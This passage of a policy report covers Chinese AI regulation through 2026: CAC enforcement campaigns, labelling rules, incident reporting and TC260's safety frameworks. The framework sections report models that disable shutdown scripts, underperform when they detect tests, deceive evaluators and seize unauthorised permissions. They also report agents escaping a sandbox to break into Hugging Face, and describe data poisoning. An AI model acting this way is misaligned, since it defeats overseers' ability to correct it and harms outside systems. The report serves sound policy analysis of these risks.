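Private companies do much of the enforcement. The CAC tells social media platforms such as Douyin and Weibo what to look for, and they delete posts and penalise accounts under the law and their own user agreements. App stores have restricted AI apps since at least July 2023, when ChatGPT apps were removed. By 2026 Huawei's store was checking generative AI apps for filings and labels before listing them. This system reaches far more content than officials could review themselves, but users may never learn whether the regulator or the platform decided to delete a post.

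### Local penalties and the 2025 campaign

Local offices imposed the first known penalties on operators of generative AI. In July 2024 Chongqing's regulator summoned the operators of websites including Lingxiang Zhiwen AI, which had offered generative AI to the public without a security assessment or a filing. It ordered them to stop the service. Mondaq's review found that local penalties across the country were mostly for missing filings or poor content control.

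The CAC also runs national clean-up campaigns under the name Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). One that began in November 2024 targeted recommendation algorithms, including those that rigged lists of trending topics or harmed delivery workers. On 30 April 2025 the CAC launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to SLW's *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse*. The first phase covered AI tools, such as unfiled models and voice-cloning apps, and how companies managed training data. The second covered uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography and running networks of fake accounts.

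By 20 June 2025, regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to CAC figures in CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). These included agents, web applications and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). About a week earlier, TechNode (2025) had reported that platforms in Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 agents. If both counts used the same definitions, Shanghai's agents made up about three-quarters of the national total. Many of the products were therefore probably small agents on a few large platforms, and very few could have been new models.

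In the same month, Shanghai's regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app in which users talk to invented characters, because the characters had generated vulgar content. Officials ordered the company to correct this immediately, improve its content review and get better at finding and removing material harmful to minors. Mondaq's account mentions no fine.

The Zhumengdao case involved a chatbot's conversations with its users, which could cause harm without reaching a wider audience. According to Webster, censors tolerate open-weight models because they can control what happens after a model produces its text. In the Zhumengdao case, however, officials objected to the output itself and made the company change its service.

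Besides the CAC, the National Cybersecurity Information Center checks chatbots. In May 2025 it named 35 apps that had collected personal data illegally, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), an AI-generated summary. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, did not lose its official support over the criticism, since the national AI fund later invested in the company.

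### The labelling rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies published rules on labelling AI content in March 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy. The agencies sent the rules to local internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities through the CAC's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025).

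Companies must add an explicit label that people can notice, such as the words "generated by AI" on a picture, and an implicit label in the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. The implicit label records that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number.

Suppose a user makes a video with an AI service and uploads it to a social media platform. The AI service adds both labels. The platform checks the metadata and adds a prominent notice of its own. Even if the user has removed the metadata, the platform must add a notice if it suspects the video is synthetic.

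Companies may omit the explicit label if a user asks for unlabelled content, such as an advertising poster. The user agreement must make the user responsible for labelling, and the company must keep records of the request for at least six months.

The labelling system works best when people use commercial services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can produce a video with no label, and the platform then has to recognise it as synthetic. Other people remove labels for money. In March 2026 Beijing's regulator began a one-month campaign whose targets included the sale of tools and lessons for removing labels, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】北京市啟動專項行動，整治AI換臉、AI生成謠言等濫用AI技術亂象*.

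Labels also matter in private lawsuits. The Guangzhou Internet Court held one AI platform liable for infringement, finding that it had failed in its duty of care partly because it did not label its output prominently. The platform also had no complaints system and did not warn users of the risks.

### Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng

The CAC began to enforce the labelling rules within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. *China TMT*, a review by the law firm Bird & Bird, described enforcement in AI and platform governance as "significantly intensified" in the last two months of 2025.

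Regulators then turned to the people posting the content. In February 2026 they announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, TechNode (2026) reported. Some of the accounts had invented stories or impersonated public figures. By early May more than 98,000 accounts had been removed for unlabelled content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). That source is another AI-generated summary, and it does not explain whether the figure includes the earlier cases.

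In the best-known labelling case, the CAC announced on 28 April 2026 that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Interim Measures and the labelling rules. According to 許, in *未落實AI生成內容標識規定 國家網信辦處罰剪映、貓箱和即夢AI*, the CAC directed its local office to summon the operators, order corrections, issue warnings and discipline the people responsible.

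Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of these penalties, and neither report mentions a fine or a removal from app stores. Jianying had more than 800 million monthly users worldwide at the end of 2024, so a long removal could have cost ByteDance a great deal. The CAC publicly criticised one of China's largest AI companies, but the known sanctions were mild.

### The 2026 campaign

Two days later, the CAC launched a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for each of the campaign's two phases. In the first phase, regulators looked for missing filings, weak safety checks and filters, unsafe training data, data poisoning, missing labels, the use of AI for illegal activities and poor safety management of open-source models. In the second, they focused on harmful content and the accounts that spread it.

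The table compares the CAC's totals for these two phases with those for the first phase of the 2025 campaign.

| Phase | Date of report | AI products | Posts and other items | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 20 June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | 6 July 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | 2 September 2026 | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar services | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

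The first phase involved four times as many products in 2026 as in 2025. This could reflect stricter enforcement, but companies were also launching far more AI products, and regulators had more time in the 2026 campaign. The CAC and its local offices had cleared only 1,586 services by 30 June 2026, so most of the 14,000 products cannot have been separately filed or registered services.

The CAC said it had "dealt with" (*chuzhi*, 处置) the 14,000 products in the first phase, a term that can include measures milder than removal. English reports can make the phase sound more severe than it was. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*, for example, describes the products as "removed from cyberspace".

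Regulators also took down nine open datasets in the first phase. The CAC did not name them or say why it removed them. They might have contained political material, personal data or deliberately false information. Although the safety of open-source models was one of the campaign's targets, the CAC did not report that anyone had withdrawn an open-weight model.

Data poisoning means adding misleading material to what a model learns from or looks up, to change its answers. In a common commercial version, a business pays an agency to fill websites with articles praising its product, and chatbots that retrieve the articles through search then recommend the product to customers. State television exposed the practice in March 2026, according to the technology publication Datayuan. The Ministry of State Security later warned that hostile foreign forces were using the same method to spread rumours.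 Officials can therefore treat data poisoning as consumer fraud or as a political threat, depending on the case.

The CAC also praised companies for their precautions. The developer MiniMax had blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, Zhipu had added checks for users who change the apparent purpose of a conversation over several messages, and DeepSeek had built tools to find manipulated training data. MiniMax's work comes closest to preventing a catastrophe, because a model that writes malware could contribute to a major cyberattack. But the CAC did not report punishing any company for lacking such protection.

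In the second phase, the CAC published seven groups of typical cases. Six concern social media accounts, whose names the CAC partly concealed. Some accounts posted fake disaster footage or used AI presenters to mislead elderly customers. Others put public figures' faces into videos of kissing and vulgar dancing, or made violent cartoons for children. Accounts in one group used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) explains that regulators class some low-grade AI content as "digital swill", partly because they object to its values and its treatment of Chinese culture.

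The seventh group concerns AI services. Agents on at least four platforms had sexual or otherwise harmful profile pictures, descriptions or conversations. The CAC listed the possible penalties for operators that refused to make changes, but did not say which operator received which penalty.

OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026) reported in July on a four-month campaign that also aimed to protect minors. The campaign's targets included "toxic animations" and unsuitable AI characters.

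### Fines under the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective January 2026. The amendments raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, with the amount depending on how serious the consequences are. According to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*, regulators may reduce or waive a penalty if a company had good compliance systems, limited the harm itself or quickly corrected a minor violation. They can also freeze the assets of foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity.

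The amended law's article on AI supports research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical rules and for monitoring and assessing risks. It does not itself set a test that a dangerous model must pass. According to Mondaq's article, companies can expect compulsory risk assessments and ethics audits.

A fine of 10 million yuan is small for a leading AI company. DeepSeek's first funding round was more than 5,000 times as large. Closure or a long removal from app stores would threaten such a company much more. None of the published AI cases includes a fine of that size, although Mondaq's review of data enforcement, *China Cross-border Data Transfer*, reports one against the travel company Ctrip in 2026.

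### Which incidents companies must report

Regulators also rely on companies to report incidents. In September 2025, TC260, the standards committee, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. It divides incidents into four grades: especially major, major, relatively large and ordinary. The grade depends on who or what the incident affects, the business losses and the harm to society.

According to Mondaq, serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks belong in the third grade or higher. The guide tells a company to report such incidents immediately if any of these conditions applies:

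- they have happened five times within 24 hours;
- they have affected more than 10,000 users;
- they may have an adverse effect on society.

These thresholds suit content that spreads or errors that recur. If a chatbot gave one user a workable method for growing a dangerous virus, that single answer would meet neither numerical threshold. The company would have to judge the answer serious enough for the upper grades and then rely on the third condition. If the same chatbot gave five answers in a day that seriously violated core socialist values, the count alone would require the company to report them.

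A separate CAC measure on cybersecurity incidents, also from September 2025, gives most network operators four hours to report a relatively large incident to their provincial internet regulator. The measure might apply if a model escaped its developer's control by breaking into other computers, although it was not written with such a model in mind.

### Rules on human-like chatbots

The CAC published draft rules on "human-like" AI services on 27 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *PRC Financial Regulation Annual Report (2026) FinTech* (2026). The rules took effect in July 2026 and address emotional dependence on chatbots, suicide and the protection of minors.

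The filing test can easily miss the harm these rules address, because users can become dependent on a service over months of conversations in which each answer is acceptable. Companies therefore have to pay attention to how the service affects the user.

The rules may also reduce companies' revenue, because a companion app earns more when people spend more time with it. Here the state is willing to interfere with a commercial AI product for largely non-political reasons. Officials can easily recognise the harm from these apps, though, since parents complain and a suicide can become national news. They may not notice that a model can help make a weapon until someone tests for that ability or uses it.

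### Published cases by ground

The next table sorts the main published cases by the reason for the action. Some cases fit more than one row. Missing labels have their own row because a company can break the labelling rules without intending to deceive anyone.

| Ground | Published cases | Known sanctions or measures |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | No named AI service; Beijing's March 2026 campaign targeted fabricated news about political affairs | None against a named AI service |
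| Missing filing | ChatGPT apps (2023); Chongqing websites (2024); unfiled services in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns | Removal from an app store; summons and an order to stop |
| Missing labels | Mobile apps (November 2025); Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng (April 2026) | Summons, correction orders, warnings and discipline of staff; removal of some apps in the 2025 cases |
| Fraud or impersonation | Accounts with cloned faces and voices, fake disasters or misleading AI presenters (2026) | Action against the accounts, with few details |
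| Sexual or vulgar content | Zhumengdao (June 2025); agents on at least four platforms (2026) | Summons and a correction order; warnings, fines, removal or closure for operators that refused to change |
| Harm to users | 35 apps that collected data illegally (May 2025); accounts with violent cartoons for children (2026) | Public naming of the apps; action against the accounts |
| Catastrophic risk | None | None |

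These cases suggest that China controls AI for reasons beyond suppressing political dissent. Regulators have put real effort into stopping fraud, protecting children and limiting the collection of personal data. People in many other countries want their governments to do the same.

A broader political explanation is harder to rule out. The Party may punish fraud and pornography partly because public anger about them would weaken its authority. Some of the non-political categories also have political uses. A ban on fake disaster footage protects people from panic, but an official could use it to hide a failed rescue by calling genuine footage a rumour. The CAC's short case descriptions do not give outsiders enough detail to check whether this has happened.

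The filing system may also explain why the political row has so few entries. If developers remove most political problems to get clearance, regulators will find few to punish after launch. This explanation does not apply to catastrophic risk, because the filing standards require no specific test for it.

### Enforcement that regulators do not publish

The campaigns in 2025 and 2026 covered about 20,000 products, but the cases in the table identify fewer than 50 services, some only by partly concealed names. The CAC chose its typical cases to warn others, so they are not a random sample. Local totals are scarce, and MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* called Shanghai's 2026 figures "a rare glimpse" of how the campaign worked.

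Political cases are especially likely to stay out of public view. If a chatbot criticised Xi Jinping, a public penalty would draw attention to the criticism, so the regulator could instead phone the company and have the answer blocked within hours. The nearly empty political row is poor evidence that regulators seldom act on political content, while the other rows are better evidence because they record actions regulators took.

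Officials could also have stopped a dangerous model in private, for example by asking its developer to delay the release. The developer would not want to alarm its investors by disclosing this, and the government would not want to advertise a dangerous ability or damage the reputation of Chinese models abroad.

But officials also have a reason to publicise the danger, if not the details. If they wanted every developer to test whether its models help with biological weapons, they could make this a target of a national campaign, as they did with data poisoning. They listed 14 targets in April 2026, and none mentions such weapons or loss of control. The targets on illegal activities and open-source models are broad enough to cover both, but HK01's report gives examples such as face-swapping, voice imitation and AI advice on finance and medicine. Neither the targets nor the published cases mention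 catastrophic risk, which suggests that it was not a priority for the CAC's campaigns, though other agencies may have acted privately.

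## Loss of control and catastrophic risk in official documents, 2023 to 2026

The CAC's standards committee, TC260, was writing about AI that copies itself and competes with people for control while the CAC's inspectors were looking for missing labels and vulgar chatbots. The committee has published three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework since 2024 and has described the danger more concretely each time. Party leaders have said less about the danger, and in vaguer terms.

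### From the Third Plenum to Xi's speech in Shanghai

The official formula that AI must "always remain under human control" predates the current worry about frontier models. Sheehan traces it to ethical norms that a science ministry expert committee published in 2021. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used the same words, which gave them his personal authority.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee on economic and political reform, told officials to set up a system for supervising AI *anquan*. The instruction is in the national security chapter of the plenum's decision, next to one on cybersecurity. In a separate passage on managing the internet, the Central Committee called for better ways to develop and manage generative AI. It named no particular risk in either place, so an official could have cited the decision to support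 testing whether AI can help make biological weapons, or to support a longer list of banned words.

Xi went further in April 2025, at a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders. He said AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The State Council repeated those three measures in its AI Plus opinions four months later. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, as Arcesati points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, so it is hard to know which emergencies Xi had in mind.

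Xi Jinping's language became sharper in 2026. In January he warned the Politburo about loss of control while discussing future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

Nine days later Xi addressed the World AI Conference. In *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System*, Xi (2026) asked, "When machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" He encouraged open source in discussing growth. On risk, he said that AI must always remain under human control, and he closed by calling for continued improvements to the measures against loss of control. According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of loss of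 control as a specifically AI risk.

Sheehan reads "always under human control" as the standard formula for humanity's control over AI, which is hard to read more narrowly. He treats "loss of control" as looser and warns readers not to assume that Xi meant a rogue AI. Even so, he found it a striking way to end a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign business. He would have expected a stronger endorsement of open source if the leadership were fully committed to it. Xi quoted an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, which Sheehan tentatively took as a hint that policy could change with the technology.

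Arcesati sees no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match what its designers intended. She reads an essay on AI, published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, as expressing a broader concern that people could lose their judgement and power to machines. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links Xi's change of tone to technical progress. She argues that leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and pay more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. If she is right about the cause, official concern should grow as Chinese models improve.

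Weapons have received less attention from the central government. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports on a central government white paper that discusses AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. The white paper appears to be the first policy document from the central government itself to highlight the two together. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI. Concordia thinks the government may have singled out chemicals mainly to draw attention to China's leading role in an international workshop on the subject.

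### Three editions of the Framework

TC260 released the three editions on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, during China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided work on the latest edition, and the drafters came from the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies.

| Subject | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
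|---|---|---|---|
| Main addition | Risks within AI systems and in their use | Wider effects on jobs, ethics and society | Agents and robots |
| Loss of control | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control | The same could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | AI already shows signs of improving itself |
| Open-weight models | No real discussion | Defects can spread to derived models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
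| Risk grading | None | Three factors | Five levels |

The 2024 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework says it is impossible to rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. A Reuters report in The Straits Times calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework, though TC260's chatbot standard had briefly mentioned self-replication earlier that year. The official English text, in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), also covers the danger that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 edition as a "toolbox" for later rules.

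In 2025 TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, along with a system that leaves final decisions to people at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). It also warned that terrorists might learn about weapons from AI systems that look up documents, and told developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that these passages had brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a large research institute, called the new principle a "major leap", according to China Daily.

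A circuit breaker works only on a system that someone still controls, so it would not help once strangers have downloaded a model's weights. The 2025 edition contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, but its main remedy, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying, was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to the next.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the first edition published after real incidents in which models broke into outside systems. It says that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. A model may also get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Others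 recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.

These examples also cast doubt on China's own tests. A company that files a chatbot with the CAC samples the model's answers and assumes the model will answer the public the same way. If a model can detect a test, a good score is weaker evidence that it is safe.

In the preface to the 2026 edition, TC260 writes that AI models have begun to optimise and improve themselves in an accelerating cycle, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their foresight and control. In 2024 the committee had described loss of control as a future risk, but here it treats the process that might lead to it as already under way.

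The opening statement of principles makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). In the same sentence, TC260 makes preventing risks the starting point and goal of governance, and says that China should study shared norms for catastrophic risks. TC260 does not say what those norms should contain, or how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should stop. The 2024 edition also told officials to put innovation first, so TC260's stated priorities have not changed even as it has described the danger in increasing detail.

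Some of the new wording in the 2026 edition comes from Xi. The preface opens with a sentence taken almost word for word from his Shanghai speech and mentions the four "questions of the times" he asked there. This shows that the technical agencies pick up his wording quickly, but it also means that the speech and the 2026 edition are not independent signs of concern.

The drafters still use *anquan* very broadly. They list foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the risks inherent in AI, a few pages after the passage on models that deceive evaluators. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a commentary published on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, finds that the 2026 edition covers all the disasters central to the American debate, as well as ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and limits on carbon emissions.

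### The Hugging Face intrusion in Chinese texts

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape isolated test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India.

Two weeks later, the box in TC260's 2026 edition described models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real external systems. It named neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, but the description fits the July intrusion closely. A second box covered agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative. According to the accompanying passage, an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and form the intention to attack by itself, and a severe case could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

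British researchers reported in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the sandbox in which they were testing it. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the report.

The intrusion supports the case for stricter control of agents, but it also gave Chinese companies an argument for publishing the weights of capable models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack because the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping.

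### Risk grades and the agent appendix

TC260 wants companies and regulators to match their precautions to the size of the risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) dates the risk-grading principles to the 2025 edition of the framework. They grade risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports that the 2026 edition has five levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow.

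Suppose a museum uses a model to answer visitors' questions, and a hospital group uses the same model to suggest drug doses for thousands of patients. The model is equally intelligent in both places, but the hospital group's system should get a higher grade because a mistake could kill someone and many more people are exposed to it. The hospital regulator would then decide which tests and approvals that grade requires.

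This approach suits products already in use, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model that only its developers have tried, because the model has no users or settled application. Its grade would depend almost entirely on how much weight regulators gave to intelligence, and a measure of general intelligence might not show whether the model can design a pathogen.

The agent appendix takes up about nine of the 48 Chinese pages. OhmyNews compares its approach to the way a company manages staff. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers, for example, would give the agent its own identity so that the company can trace every payment. It would let the agent use the payment system but not the personnel files. A person would approve any unusually large transfer. When the company retired the agent, it would cancel the agent's passwords and shut down any processes still running.

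These are sound precautions against mistakes and fraud, and they would also make it harder for a misbehaving agent to cause damage outside its task. But they depend on the agent keeping to its permissions, and the same edition describes models that obtain permissions nobody gave them.

Regulators also lack tests. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails and checks for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official adviser described a system in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Such a system could become a serious check on frontier models if the tests covered dangerous abilities.

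### What binds companies in December 2026

The Framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. But Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the 2026 edition as a benchmark when they oversee AI products.

The Framework can also become law in stages. Sheehan and Singer think China will probably turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the 2024 edition, and the government put some of the labelling standards into effect within a year. Progress on the passages about loss of control has been slower.

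| Measure | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance without penalties | Published 14 September 2026 |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Government policy; no penalties of their own | Issued May 2026 |
| Standard on agent safety | Mandatory once in force | In drafting since at least September |
| Ethics review | Binding for listed kinds of research | General rules in force since December 2023; draft for AI published August 2025 |
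| General AI law | Binding once adopted | Unfinished; no national law |

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the guidelines on agents. Developers are to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own, and they keep the final say. A Reuters report in The Standard describes these provisions as requirements, but the Chinese title given by HK01 calls the document "implementation opinions". Like the AI Plus opinions, it mainly addresses government departments. A regulator seeking to fine a company for a runaway agent would probably have to rely on a law such as the Cybersecurity Law.

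The mandatory standard would go further than the recommended standard for chatbots because companies would have to comply with it. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for AI standards in 2026 and has proposed eight new standards in a report. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI says it expects a basic security framework for agents to come first. TC260's report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so the final standard could cover some forms of loss of control. TC260 has yet to settle the tests that will determine whether the standard covers catastrophic forms.

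Ethics review could apply to a model before its release. Under rules in force since December 2023, institutions must submit certain research to an ethics committee, and outside experts must review the most sensitive projects a second time. These include highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health. A frontier language model would not necessarily qualify, and a committee familiar with patient consent may have little knowledge of self-replication. MIIT's August 2025 draft applies the same approach specifically to AI.

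The general AI law has taken longest. The State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024, then left it out of its plan for 2025. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader legislation. In October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered draft laws by experts, which can influence the final text but are not binding. The NDRC promised faster work in November. For now, the main statute to mention AI risk is the amended Cybersecurity Law, and its new clause on AI adds no legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

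### Developers' promises and published tests

Some Chinese developers have promised more than the law requires. In May 2024 Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The domestic pledge that leading Chinese companies signed in December 2024 covers safety teams, transparency and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but sets no condition under which they would stop developing or deploying a model.

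Chinese institutions jointly set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

The most detailed Chinese proposal for stopping a dangerous model came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The lines divide models into three zones:

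- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who uses the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

When the laboratory first tested leading models that month, it found none in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

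The laboratory has since made the tests harder. Its February 2026 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways too. The researchers also studied whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memories and tools, observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tested self-replication when computing resources were scarce. The report also proposes ways to reduce these risks.

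Concordia runs a monitoring platform that covered 47 frontier models from around the world by July 2026. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen several times over, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These results are useful because Concordia does not sell the models, but an outside group usually cannot test a model before its developer releases it.

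Chinese laboratories that publish tests of dangerous abilities are hard to count, because the number depends on which disclosures qualify. DeepSeek published a safety report on R1, but only with the later peer-reviewed paper. Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.3 had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. This is good evidence of the model's hacking ability, but the company presented it as good news for defenders, and it does not show whether Z.ai had set a limit beforehand. A stricter count would include only developers that regularly test for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before release and publish the results, and neither of these disclosures would be enough to qualify.

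Chinese companies are doing some safety work internally. In October 2026 Concordia reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department, that DeepSeek was trying to stop its agents from cheating on their tasks, and that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Outsiders can judge such work only when a company chooses to describe it. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory placed a Chinese model in the red zone, it could recommend that the developer suspend the model but could not order the suspension.

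## China's response to calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese government can order a company to suspend a dangerous model, and it could promise other governments that it would do so. China has signed or joined several international statements on the dangers of AI since 2023, but none commits it to slowing the development of a model.

### From Bletchley to Lima

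In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories agreed to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, but they set no limits on what companies could build.

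Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had appeared two weeks earlier. It calls for testing AI according to its level of risk and objects to countries that form exclusive groups or use a technological monopoly to hold others back, a complaint Beijing repeated in 2026.

China made its clearest and narrowest commitment in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the commitment included no way to check compliance. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul.

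### The reaction to Amodei and Altman

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models. He also wanted independent monitors inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress "should be slower".

Chinese state media attacked the idea of a slowdown. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China's AI industry down, according to Channel NewsAsia. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club whose founders write the rules before deciding whom to invite. The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long supported American controls on chip exports to China.

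Neither newspaper makes policy. China Daily, which the Party's Propaganda Department runs mainly for foreign readers, tends to stay close to official positions in its editorials. The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, but is a nationalist tabloid that often goes further than Chinese diplomats do.

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, speaking for the government, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In a milder statement the next day, he said that AI was developing at incredible speed and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it "getting out of control", ETV Bharat reported. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. The foreign ministry doesn't regulate AI companies, so its call for safeguards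 gave DeepSeek and Moonshot no new duties.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more worried about American models. He wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. As a minister he has more authority than an editorial writer, especially on what the security services fear. But he proposed stronger security in China, which does not require anyone to slow down.

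The statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Even the Global Times accepted that people could lose control of AI, and argued that excluding China would make this more likely. The editorials objected to American companies setting the terms, and the ministry proposed that the United Nations set them instead. None of the statements said whether developers should build the most capable models more slowly, and officials can call for safeguards and human control without delaying training.

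Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Even if he is right, the two governments may not accept the same remedy.

### The AI dialogue with the United States

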